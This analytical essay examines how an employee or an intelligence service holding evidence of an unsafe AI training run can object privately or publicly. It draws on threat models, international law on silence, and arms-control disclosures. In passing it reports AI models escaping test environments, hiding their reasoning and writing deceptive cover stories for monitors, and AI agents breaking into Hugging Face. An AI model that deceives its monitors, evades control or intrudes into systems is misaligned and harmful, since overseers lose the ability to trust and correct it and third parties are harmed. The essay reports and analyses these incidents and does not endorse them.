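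Axelrod and Iliev let the roll of a die set the stakes. Suppose that the service's sensor has a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year if it stays secret and a 10 per cent chance if the readings are published. Their equation then puts the sensor's value, V, at about 4.5, and the service should publish only on a roll of 4 or more. Now suppose that the service instead gives the readings to a regulator, who questions every large developer so that Larkfield has no particular reason to suspect a sensor. If that raises S, the sensor's chance of lasting another year after its readings are used, to 0.7, V rises to 9.8. The service should then act on a roll of 2 or more, so hiding the reason for an intervention lets it intervene more often.

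The memo, by contrast, will soon lose its value as leverage, because the run will finish in ten weeks and Larkfield may rewrite its framework before then. Axelrod and Iliev find that when a resource has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving unused, its owner should use it at once, even for low stakes. The employee and the foreign service could therefore be right to make opposite choices about when to use their evidence, even if it is equally damaging and concerns the same run.

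The service also has little reason to save the sensor for a more important occasion if there is a serious chance that Larkfield's AI model will escape human control before training ends. A series of smaller violations is harder to judge. In the theoretical model, early use is better when the stakes are steady, because waiting never brings a better opportunity, but the service should wait if a few rare events matter far more than the rest. Tolerating minor breaches may therefore be sensible for a service that expects one of its twenty data centres to do something much worse one day.

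The model leaves out that small violations accumulate as evidence. If disclosing one skipped test would cause Larkfield a loss of 4, the threat would fail even if the company fully believed it, because b is 10. Disclosing a record of five skipped tests might cause a loss of 20. An employee who waits for the fifth gains leverage, but the company keeps skipping tests in the meantime, so waiting is defensible only if the danger from each one is small.

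### Threats in private and in public

Kurizaki (2007) shows in *Efficient Secrecy* that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, because the threatened leader can yield quietly. In most earlier theories of crisis diplomacy, public threats were more effective because a leader who backed down from one would look weak at home. Kurizaki's game also gives the threatened leader a domestic audience, which punishes him politically for giving in to a public demand. He illustrates the result with the Alaska boundary dispute.

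To add Kurizaki's logic to the Larkfield model, let a be the extra cost of giving in publicly, perhaps because investors would lose confidence in the management. Larkfield then yields to a public threat only if cL exceeds b + a. Suppose a public ultimatum raises c to 0.9 but a is 18. Larkfield refuses, because its expected loss of 27 is less than the 28 it would cost to give in. A private threat with a c of only 0.5 would have succeeded, because the expected loss of 15 exceeds the cost of 10.

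Katagiri and Min, who used computational methods to study crisis diplomacy, warn that talks that start between leaders, before officials have privately settled the details, are less likely to stay private and more likely to become public posturing.

But Larkfield can sack an engineer who threatens it, a risk that governments don't face from each other. The company learns from a private threat whom to investigate, and has time to do so. Kurizaki's result therefore suits a government or a major customer better than it suits an employee, unless the employee has good legal protection or can send the message through someone else.

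### Leaving or speaking up

An employee can also withdraw her labour. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) distinguishes exit, or leaving an organisation that is getting worse, from voice, or trying to change it by complaining. Hirschman thought the two tended to work against each other, since people who leave take their complaints with them. Organisations may even welcome their critics' departure.

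Hirschman first thought that exit generally required no sacrifice, apart from the pull of loyalty, while voice took time and effort. He later wrote that the American protests of 1970 had reminded him that voice isn't always a burden, because some people want to protest for its own sake. Leaving a laboratory, however, usually does require a sacrifice. A researcher who leaves loses her access, and any later evidence will have to come from somebody else.

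An objector who stays can also lose leverage. City Ethics, a website about local government, describes Hirschman's account of the "official dissenter", a member of the team whose accepted role is to disagree. Such a person agrees to keep the group's secrets, and so gives up the threat to resign in protest and tell the public why. Larkfield could easily take away the woman's leverage by giving her a seat on an internal safety committee on condition that she stay silent outside it.

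*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* accounts for how the powerful side responds to complaints. In its model, complaints work when that side depends on the people complaining and those people could credibly leave. A specialist with three job offers can meet both conditions without resigning, but an engineer whom Larkfield could replace next week meets neither, however good her evidence is.

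### Do laboratories give in to their staff?

Wiblin thinks they often do. He calls the record of efforts to hold AI companies to account "pretty remarkable" given the modest work that has gone into them. He argues that many people inside the companies want to behave well, and that managers fear losing staff and recruits who come to see the company as the villain. He adds that this kind of pressure can work faster than legislation. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the leaders of the recent unrest as elite researchers, which fits Wiblin's argument because their departure would hurt a company most.

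The best-documented test concerns a contract clause at Google DeepMind that barred British staff for life from criticising the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, the research scientist Andreas Kirsch raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026, and he says nothing changed. On October 21, after resigning, he published the clause, and another former employee described it to the BBC. Current staff checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion. Nine days later, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. The company has also stopped applying the restriction to new hires after they leave, but existing contracts remain unchanged.

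Here exit strengthened voice, contrary to what one would expect from Hirschman's theory, because the people leaving told those who stayed something they did not know. The case is weaker evidence against Kurizaki. Kirsch's private complaint failed, but it had no threat behind it, so it is not the kind of message Kurizaki analysed. Google also gave up little, since one employee already doubted that the clause was enforceable. Both people who resigned did so over Google's military work, and IBTimes UK reports no change in that work.

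Anthropic's response to criticism of its draft bill looks similar. The company agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws, but according to Wiblin, it offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, not halt training. After the dismissed researchers published their letter, OpenAI agreed that keeping frontier models open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including itself, but it did not reinstate anyone. In each of these disputes, the company conceded points where b was probably small.

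*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes another dispute that staff won, and it draws on internal Slack messages. If a manager gives in to employees on an internal channel, the press may therefore report it, and the manager would then face the public consequences that leaders avoid in Kurizaki's theory. If managers expect such leaks, quiet pressure will work less well than the theory implies.

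None of these cases shows that employees can stop a training run. A run is worth far more to a developer than a contract clause, so employees would need more collective leverage to stop one. Suppose that Larkfield would lose 1 for each of the 24 people who know the run's design if they left. One resignation would not matter much, but eleven would bring the loss to 11, which exceeds b. If nobody wants to sign first, the staff could privately collect pledges to resign and reveal the names only after the eleventh signature, so that no one faced the company alone.

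The six people who have read the memo would need five more colleagues to sign, and would have to give them a reason. If they shared the memo's contents, Larkfield would have eleven possible sources for a later leak instead of six, which would make the leaker harder to identify. But any of the five could immediately tell the head of training about it.

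## Objecting in private and in public: what publicity changes

The woman at Larkfield might conclude that she can't object without exposing someone. She would reason that an objection has to say what Larkfield did wrong, and that she can't say that without evidence. Her only evidence is a memo that six people have read. The foreign service could persuade itself to stay silent about its sensor in the same way.

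This reasoning is mistaken because having evidence is different from showing it. Accusing Larkfield with no evidence would be reckless, but she has read the memo, so she can make the accusation without showing the memo. She has to show it only if she needs to convince someone who doubts her. Objections that don't accuse anyone may need no proof.

### Questions, inspections and reservations

Larkfield's safety framework is public, so anyone who reads it, such as a journalist, a customer or a state senator, can ask whether the company carried out its halfway tests. But a question about "the current run" narrows the possible sources to the 400 people who know of it, and one that mentions the head of training's admission narrows them to the memo's six readers. Asking about every large run since Larkfield published the framework would be safer.

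If Larkfield lied in reply, that could help her. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If Larkfield announced that the tests had gone well, it would break a second rule, and the memo would help prove both breaches. A refusal to answer would be much weaker evidence, because companies often ignore questions.

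Requesting an inspection leaves someone else to find the evidence. This works only where someone has a right to inspect, and using that right may itself require some evidence. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state requesting a short-notice inspection of another member's site must include the information that prompted its concern. No such treaty covers Larkfield, but a customer whose contract allows safety audits could ask for the test records. If the customer asked all its suppliers for theirs, Larkfield would have no reason to suspect a leak.

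In a reservation of rights, the objector declares that it doesn't accept the conduct and keeps any claims it may have. It doesn't have to allege any facts. A company may well ignore the reservation, but between states it can matter a good deal, because a state that says nothing may lose its claim.

The original argument is therefore wrong about objecting, but a weaker version applies to persuasion. If she wants strangers to act against Larkfield, she will usually have to give them something they can check.

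Going public can affect her right to object, her practical power to keep objecting, and the room she and Larkfield have to settle. It may strengthen some of these and weaken others. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) mentions a secret 1975 deal in which Brazil agreed to cancel its order for German nuclear reprocessing plants in return for American arms and security guarantees. Someone leaked the deal to the US press, and Brazil withdrew. The United States could still object to Brazil's nuclear programme, and did so for years, but it had lost the settlement.

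Secrecy can weaken an objector too. Carnegie and Carson point out that once the United States was helping a country hide its nuclear programme, that country could threaten to reveal it. Likewise, if the woman agreed to keep quiet in exchange for the tests, Larkfield could later expose her part in hiding the breach. Her legal protection may also depend on whether she speaks to a regulator or to the public.

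### When a state's silence counts as consent

In international law, a protest tells another state that the objector does not accept its conduct or its claim. Acquiescence is acceptance that others infer from a failure to protest. In *Pedra Branca* (2008), the International Court of Justice awarded Singapore an islet that Malaysia also claimed, partly because Malaysia had not reacted to Singapore's conduct there. The court held that silence can count as acceptance, but only when the other state's conduct calls for a response.

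Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The International Law Commission, a UN body that works on codifying international law, concluded in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as lawful (conclusion 10). This applies only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction, as they may when the practice harms its interests.

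A state is in a position to react only if it knows about the practice and has enough time and ability to act. The Commission also treats a state as knowing about a practice so public that it must have heard of it.

Larkfield's training cannot create customary law, since the Commission does not count private companies' conduct as state practice. Suppose instead that a government is training the model, and that the foreign service's government has secretly known for a year and said nothing. The silent government had knowledge and time to react, and the commentary makes no exception for knowledge gained by spying. That government might argue that it could not act without exposing its source, but the Commission does not discuss whether that counts as inability. The Commission does allow a state to offer other explanations for its inaction, but giving this one would confirm that there was a source.

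In practice, a government that stays silent risks little while the run remains secret. To use that silence against it, another state would have to show that the government knew about the run, and the proof is in the government's own files. The Commission also finds it hard to see how confidential conduct could help form a customary rule before other states know of it. On that view, a government can't acquire a customary right to train dangerous models by doing so in secret.

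When one holder of the evidence publishes it, another can be forced to speak. *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden*, an article on espionage from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, argues that silence about a secret operation shows nothing about its legality, since the victim may not know about it, but that victims of publicly known espionage would be expected to protest. If a newspaper revealed the training run, a government that had stayed silent could no longer plead ignorance and would have limited time to respond.

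A government can also protest to the other side alone. The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require an injured state to notify the responsible state of its claim, but they don't require it to tell anyone else. A state can lose its claim under the articles if it validly acquiesces in the claim's lapse. A confidential note that identifies the claim and reserves the state's rights should prevent that, even if it omits how the state found out.

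But a private note may not be enough for a state that opposes an emerging customary rule and wants to stay outside it. Under the 2018 conclusions, the state must object clearly, make its objection known to other states and maintain it persistently, although the objection can be a plain oral or written statement. The government in this example could preserve its position without revealing that it had caught anybody by announcing that it does not accept any right to train models above a certain size without independent tests.

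Private protests make the public record misleading. In *Quantum of Silence*, a study of the law on the use of force, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) define silence as the lack of a publicly discernible response, so a state that has protested only in confidential notes counts as silent. They conclude that no quantity of silence has clear doctrinal force, which should reassure governments that object only in private.

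Scholars also disagree about what a court is doing when it infers consent. In *State Silence as Acceptance*, Azaria (2024) treats acquiescence as a presumption of acceptance, justified on partly probabilistic and partly normative grounds. In *Not All State Silences 'Speak'*, she rejects the court's assumption that a state whose silence leads to this presumption has communicated something. Her view seems to fit a government protecting a spy better, because that government is trying to communicate nothing, though it may still be presumed to have accepted.

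The accused state's silence can also matter. Many international courts can hear a case only if a dispute exists, and Azaria argues in *Inferring a 'dispute' from state silence* that a court may sometimes infer one when a state does not answer a claim. The state must have known of the claim, the circumstances must have called for a reaction, and a reasonable time must have passed. So even an unanswered private protest might help the objector get a case heard later.

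### Private channels between governments

Governments can agree in advance on a place to raise suspicions privately. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1972 by creating the Standing Consultative Commission under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The commission also covered the interim agreement on offensive missiles signed the same day. Under Article XIII of the treaty, its duties included considering questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a delegate could ask about something odd without alleging a breach. The commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both sides agreed.

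The treaty also made asking questions less risky. In Article XII, each side accepted that the other would watch it by its own technical means, chiefly satellites, and agreed not to interfere with them. When American officials asked about something in a satellite image, they still revealed to Moscow what had caught their analysts' attention, just as the photograph shown in Delhi in 1995 revealed this to India. But Moscow had at least promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification.

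The commission had some success. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles in flight, which might have been prohibited testing. The American delegation raised the matter. The State Department told Congress in 1978 that the Soviet side had denied any violation and that the activity had stopped soon afterwards. Moscow could stop without admitting anything, which would have been harder after a public accusation.

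Private talks did not settle the dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States discovered in 1983. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan's administration publicly accused the Soviet government of a violation from 1984 onwards, but it admitted the violation only in 1989, under a different leader. Publicity may have kept attention on the issue, but it did not produce a quick result either.

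The US–China channel of September 2026 is for reporting dangerous AI incidents, whereas the 1972 commission dealt with compliance with agreed limits. No treaty restricts frontier training, so a Chinese official who suspected an unsafe American run could not cite an obligation that it violated. He could still use the channel to ask whether something had gone wrong at a particular data centre, but asking would reveal that China was watching it, and this monitoring would not have the protection that Article XII gave to satellites.

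### Can publicity weaken the rule itself?

So far, the reasons for privacy have been to protect the objector or make a settlement easier. Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations may also damage the rule, in two ways. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns many others are cheating may expect less disgrace if it cheats too. Under the threat mechanism, a state that learns a dangerous neighbour has cheated may break the rule to defend itself.

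Their model has an enforcer, a possible violator and an onlooker. Suppose the onlooker values each state's compliance at n and would gain g by breaking the rule itself, plus a further m in security if the possible violator had already broken it. If n is between g and g + m, the onlooker complies when it knows the other state is complying, but cheats when it knows the other state is cheating.

If the enforcer publishes nothing, the onlooker cannot tell whether there was no violation or whether the enforcer found one that it could not reverse and hid it. Let p be the probability that the other state had only a weak motive to cheat, and q the probability that the enforcer could have made it stop. The onlooker then complies if:

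p(n − g) > (1 − p)(1 − q)(g + m − n)

Suppose n is 5, g is 3, m is 6 and q is 0.5. If p is 0.7, the left side is 1.4 and the right side is 0.6, so the onlooker complies. If p falls to 0.4, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 1.2, so the onlooker breaks the rule even though nobody has published a violation. Hiding violations therefore works only while onlookers trust each other a fair amount. In the model, the enforcer hides a violation only if it can't reverse that violation and publicity would cause another one that secrecy would prevent. Otherwise it publicises what it knows.

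Carnegie and Carson tested this prediction on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes after the Non-Proliferation Treaty emerged, using declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In each, officials thought the country would not give up its programme and feared other countries would follow. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a weapon. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding to keep Israel's nuclear status secret.

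The United States publicised the other eight. It did not expect Brazil to give in, but it saw little risk that others would react. South Korea was more vulnerable to pressure because it depended on American military protection and $225 million a year in military aid. American officials quietly consulted potential nuclear suppliers and authorised leaks to newspapers. In 1976 South Korea suspended talks on a reprocessing plant and then its whole weapons programme. Carnegie and Carson count private sharing with other governments as publicity, so this success doesn't show that a public accusation would have worked as well.

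All 13 cases fit their theory, though they concede that the Pakistan case has other possible explanations. They also argue that the United States was not simply protecting its friends, since neither Iraq nor India was an ally. The documents are good evidence of what American officials feared but weaker evidence that those fears were right, because nobody can observe how many countries would have sought weapons if Washington had publicised Israel's weapons in 1969.

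Concealment also had a drawback, because others cannot trust an enforcer that sometimes hides violations to reveal the next one. The world learned how far Iraq's programme had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. Carnegie and Carson suggest that fear of further hidden violations may have contributed to the decision to give international inspectors more power.

A rival laboratory that learned Larkfield had saved three weeks by skipping tests might skip its own. But if the Attorney General or Larkfield's customers could force Larkfield to run the tests, the theory implies that publicity is better, since rivals would see that Larkfield had gained nothing by cheating. Carnegie and Carson also note that publicity makes no meaningful difference where states already assume that violations are common, and AI companies may well assume this about each other.

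There is a bigger problem with applying the theory to training. The American officials were trying to limit how many countries had nuclear weapons, but if a single training run could cause a catastrophe, hiding it might keep other developers respecting the rule while leaving everyone exposed to the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

### Insiders who protest without evidence

Jacob Coxon changed some minds without evidence when he left Anthropic, although Carnegie and Carson assume that an enforcer needs evidence to change an onlooker's mind. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely believed their technology could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* complains that he pointed to no actual harm. Yet within days of his statement, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for frontier development to slow down.

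The same article attributes the industry's alarm to months of incidents in which models broke out of test environments, and says that concern rose considerably after Coxon spoke. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Coxon with tipping a "preference cascade", in which people begin to state a view they have held privately because they see others doing so. That would explain how Coxon could have an effect without revealing anything about Anthropic's models, since by speaking he showed his colleagues that others shared their view.

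He also kept his ability to object. In October he told New York City lawmakers that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. He asked for a slowdown so that computer scientists could catch up. The council gave him an official audience, but it is far from being able to inspect a training run.

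David Robinson's protest was more specific. He resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years there. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes at length, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had experience making aircraft fly safely or preventing reactor meltdowns. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and, before building much more capable models, to develop new science for making models behave safely when nobody is watching.

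A reporter could check part of Robinson's claim without a secret document, by looking at the careers of OpenAI's safety staff. Many of his colleagues could have made the same observation, so it exposed only Robinson, who had signed the essay. His former job also made it difficult to dismiss him as uninformed. In a public reply, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI conceded that the core of the critique was "substantial and correct" but did not promise to hire anybody. Mowshowitz objected that Robinson's remedy would not be enough for much more powerful systems.

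The "Pacing the Frontier" letter relied on having many signatories. More than 1,000 AI workers signed it in July 2026, and Tom's Hardware summarises it as a call for the US government to control AI research and ensure that it was safe and secure. Such a long list protects the people on it, but it also limits what the letter can contain, since information that 1,000 people at competing companies can all vouch for is hardly confidential. The voluntary accord that followed in September falls well short of government control, and it's hard to tell whether the letter influenced it.

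The staff who spoke to Axios in November chose to remain anonymous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

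Using so many sources protects each of them. If 24 of the 400 people who know about Larkfield's run had spoken to a reporter, a manager who sacked one of the 400 at random would have a 94 per cent chance of sacking someone who hadn't. Mills also doesn't name any model or test in the article, which keeps the pool of possible sources large. But the number of sources may make the evidence look stronger than it is, because 24 people who attended the same meeting are not independent witnesses.

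Both companies responded to the report. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and disclosed that it had delayed early training of a recent model for more security work. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price that day, but IBTimes UK does not link the fall to the report.

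### The complaint that they proved nothing

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the safety fears as "made up", and Chinese officials called them fearmongering. Tom's Hardware raises the suspicion that rules restricting powerful models could help the large Western companies shut out cheaper Chinese competitors, so their support for a slowdown may not be disinterested confirmation of the protesters' claims. Huang also has an interest, because Nvidia sells the chips.

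The complaint is fair in that a resignation is better evidence of sincerity than of danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory is dangerously careless. If researchers are three times as likely to resign in protest from a careless laboratory as from a careful one, a resignation should raise that estimate to 43 per cent. If they resign mainly because of general beliefs about AI, and are only 1.2 times as likely to leave a careless laboratory, the estimate should rise only to 23 per cent. Outsiders don't know which ratio is closer to correct.

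But not all the protesters were trying to prove a hidden breach. Coxon and Robinson both claimed that nobody knows how to make much more capable models reliably safe. A leaked memo couldn't establish that, but a company could go a long way towards refuting it by publishing a method that works. Neither company did so when it answered Axios, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead. Mills also quotes a post by Anthropic's alignment lead saying that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

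A protest without evidence can also lead to evidence. If Congress took up Casar's suggestion, it could call the employees as witnesses and ask for documents that no reporter could obtain safely. In that respect, the Axios sources' protest was similar to a request for an inspection by anyone with the power to carry one out.

This would be less useful to the woman at Larkfield, whose complaint is about two particular tests and who has about ten weeks before the run ends. If she resigned with a general warning that AI companies are moving too fast, Larkfield's chief executive could agree with her and still continue the run without the tests.

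## Selective release: showing less, or showing it to fewer

The woman at Larkfield needs to say something more specific than that AI companies are moving too fast, but she doesn't want to hand the whole memo to the public. Selective release means giving out only part of the evidence, only its conclusion, or giving it only to chosen recipients. It can take five forms:

- The conclusion alone: she states that Larkfield skipped its halfway tests and shows nothing.
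- The same fact from a less sensitive source: she points to something that many more people could have seen, and never mentions the memo.
- Part of the evidence: she publishes a sentence from the memo, or a detail that only an insider would know.
- All of the evidence to chosen recipients: she shows the memo to a regulator or a lawyer and to nobody else.
- A commitment now and the evidence later: she fixes the memo's contents today, in a way that will let her prove when she had it, but keeps the memo secret for the time being.

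Before choosing, she has to consider who will believe the release, what it reveals about the source and method, and how much leverage it leaves her.

### The conclusion alone

In February 2026, a US official accused DeepSeek of training on banned Blackwell chips but released little more than that conclusion, and would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters quoted two former White House officials who treated the accusation as fact. Both used it to argue against selling advanced chips to China, so they may already have been inclined to believe it.

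According to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, the official also predicted that DeepSeek would claim to have used Huawei's chips. If DeepSeek did, people would see either a correct prediction or a refutation of the accusation, depending on whether they trusted the official or DeepSeek, and nobody could settle the matter without the evidence the official had withheld.

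A similar difficulty arose in 2022, when the United States said that Russia planned to release a fake video as a pretext for invading Ukraine. In *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, Harrington (2022) asks what people should conclude if no such video appears. The intelligence may have been wrong, or Russia may have dropped the plan because the United States exposed it.

Releasing only the conclusion protects the source fairly well and lets the holder keep all its evidence. However, Jones (2026) points out in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study, that each declassified report identifies a person or organisation that the United States is secretly watching, who can then improve their security. DeepSeek, for example, now knows that Washington is interested in its data centre in Inner Mongolia.

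The credibility of a conclusion released without evidence depends heavily on who states it. In 2019 the Trump administration accused Iran of firing missiles at American drones but published no video or other evidence. Carnegie and Carson, writing in Good Authority at the time, described highly unusual public complaints from allies in the Middle East, Germany and Japan about American claims that lacked details. They thought the president's reputation for false statements made the problem worse, as did the memory of the Bush administration's false claim in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

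If the woman posts her conclusion anonymously from a new account, readers will have no track record to check, so they will have to judge the conclusion by how plausible it sounds.

### What an audience infers from silence

Readers will probably also wonder why she hasn't shown them any evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate 1981 papers why people can reasonably take missing evidence for weak evidence. They wrote mainly about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the reasoning also applies to accusations.

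Imagine many people holding evidence whose strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Showing it has no drawbacks, nobody can forge it, and everyone wants to be believed. If they all stayed silent, the audience would assume an average strength of 50, so anyone with evidence stronger than 50 would gain by showing it. Once they did, the audience would assume an average of 25 for those still silent, and holders above 25 would show theirs too. The average would then fall to 12.5, and this would continue until only holders with evidence of zero strength stayed silent.

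But the argument assumes that showing evidence costs nothing. Let r be the share of holders who can't show their evidence, however strong it is, because that would expose a source. The audience knows r but can't tell which holders these are. Everyone else shows evidence stronger than x, where x is the strength that the audience assumes when a holder shows nothing. Setting x equal to the average among silent holders gives:

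x = 100√r / (1 + √r)

If a quarter of holders have a source to protect (r = 25 per cent), x is 33. Half of all holders then stay silent. Half of the silent holders are protecting a source, and their evidence has an average strength of 50. The other half have weak evidence, with an average strength of 17. If r rises to 81 per cent, x rises to 47.

So silence does much less damage when the audience knows there is often a good reason for it. But x never rises above 50, the audience's estimate before anyone said anything. A need for secrecy can explain why someone withholds evidence without indicating that the evidence is strong, and holders with weak evidence can give the same explanation. The estimate could be higher if the most sensitive sources usually supplied the best evidence, but outsiders would have trouble checking this.

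An intelligence service benefits from this because everyone knows it has sources to protect. The woman at Larkfield would have to explain her reason, and the explanation itself would give information away. If she wrote that she couldn't show the document because only six people had read it, Larkfield would know which document she meant.

### The same fact from a safer source

In October 1962 the United States had secret information about the Soviet missiles in Cuba from U-2 spy plane photographs of the sites and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was spying for Britain and the United States. When the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations called the American evidence false, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, displayed the photographs in the Security Council. The public learned about Penkovsky only later.

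Walton (2022) argues in *Can Intelligence Tell How Far Putin Will Go?* that President Kennedy could show the photographs because the Soviet Union already knew about the U-2, having shot one down in 1960. Carnegie and Carson disagree, writing in Good Authority that, according to declassified memos, showing the pictures did considerable damage to sources and methods.

Both accounts could be partly right, since Moscow could know about an aircraft without knowing how much its cameras could see. *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972), a CIA officer's account of presenting the photographs abroad, gives the resolution of the best ones as about three feet. When a French journalist asked how high the plane had been flying, Kent told him the altitude was secret.

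Using the photographs kept Penkovsky out of the public argument, but the KGB still identified him as a spy and executed him about six months after Stevenson's speech.

The photographs also could not show everything Penkovsky knew. According to Walton, he had revealed that Soviet claims to a vast nuclear arsenal were a bluff, which helped Kennedy judge how far he could push. Safer sources often show what somebody can do but not what they intend to do. Before the invasion of Ukraine, for example, anyone could buy satellite images of the troops near the border, but the images did not settle whether Vladimir Putin intended to invade.

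At Larkfield, the schedule of jobs on the company's computers might be safer to cite than the memo. If 90 engineers can see the schedule and it contains no halfway tests, any of them could report that the tests are missing. Larkfield would then have log2(90), or 6.5 bits, of uncertainty about the source, compared with 2.6 bits if she quoted the memo. The schedule is weaker evidence, because the company could say it ran the tests on other machines. But it may be enough to justify asking Larkfield for the results, and she could still use the memo if the company lied.

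She would have to check that the schedule shows what she says it does. If her account included a detail that appears only in the memo, such as the reason for skipping the tests, Larkfield would soon realise she was relying on something else.

### Part of the evidence

The United States released its evidence against a Russian missile, the 9M729, in stages. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had broken the treaty, but didn't name the missile or cite any evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how later editions of the department's yearly report gradually added details. The 2018 edition listed what the United States had already told Russia, including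 the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia responded over five years. Russia denied any wrongdoing, accused the United States of breaking the treaty, and demanded more information to find out how the Americans had detected the missile. An accused party may have a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can also use the request to look for the leak. Larkfield's lawyers, for example, might offer to investigate once the woman supplied the date and title of her document.

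Publishing one detail, the missile's name, made a complete denial by Russia untenable. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* records that Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly named the missile in November 2017. According to Coats, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after the Americans published the name, and then claimed that its range was within the limit.

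A year later Coats explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither type of test looked like a violation by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range. The public could follow this reasoning without seeing any tracking data, but Coats also revealed to Russia that American analysts had recognised the same missile in both types of test.

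By June 2019 NATO's defence ministers were jointly pressing Russia to comply. Russia still said the missile was legal, and the treaty ended that August when the United States withdrew. The growing detail may have helped unite the allies, but it did not make Russia give up the missile.

The woman could use a detail as Ford used the missile's name. Larkfield presumably has an internal name for its package of halfway tests, and all 400 people on the project may know it. If she used that name in an anonymous complaint, the company would realise that the complaint came from an insider but would still have 400 possible sources. Outsiders wouldn't recognise the name, so it would worry Larkfield more than it would convince a newspaper.

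A fragment can also be too ambiguous to persuade anyone. In 2019 the US military released a video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a damaged tanker. Even allies questioned it, according to Good Authority, because viewers could interpret it in several ways and had nothing else to compare it with. The Reagan administration released aerial photographs of Soviet military sites in Latin America in the 1980s, and Democrats complained that it had chosen them for political purposes. A redacted audit report can raise the same suspicion, since readers don't know what the missing passages contain.

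#### A victim that accused nobody

Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, released part of its evidence before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described a malicious dataset that had exploited two weaknesses in the company's systems. Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion, that the attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events, and that it didn't know which model was involved. It had reported the intrusion to the police.

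The company had closed the weaknesses before describing them, so the description gave other attackers little help. It did not publish the log. It also limited who saw the log during the investigation, though partly by accident. The safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers, and the analysis did not send the stolen credentials recorded in the log outside the company. An employee who pastes a secret memo into a commercial chatbot to ask for advice gives a copy to an AI company, possibly the one she is complaining about.

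Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models had been involved. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). The order of events doesn't prove that the first post prompted OpenAI to look. Hugging Face had described what happened without guessing who did it, so it had nothing to retract, and it would still have had the log if the culprit had denied everything. It was also in an easier position than most evidence holders, because its evidence came from its own servers and it had no informant to protect.

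#### Releasing a little at a time

A holder that releases one part of its evidence can threaten to release another. *Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman, 2019) describes how Israel has used intelligence this way against Hizballah, the Lebanese armed group. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister showed the UN General Assembly a map of three sites in Beirut where he said Hizballah was converting rockets into precision-guided missiles. Hizballah emptied the sites within days and had to find new ones, but continued the project. Israel then published further intelligence as it obtained it.

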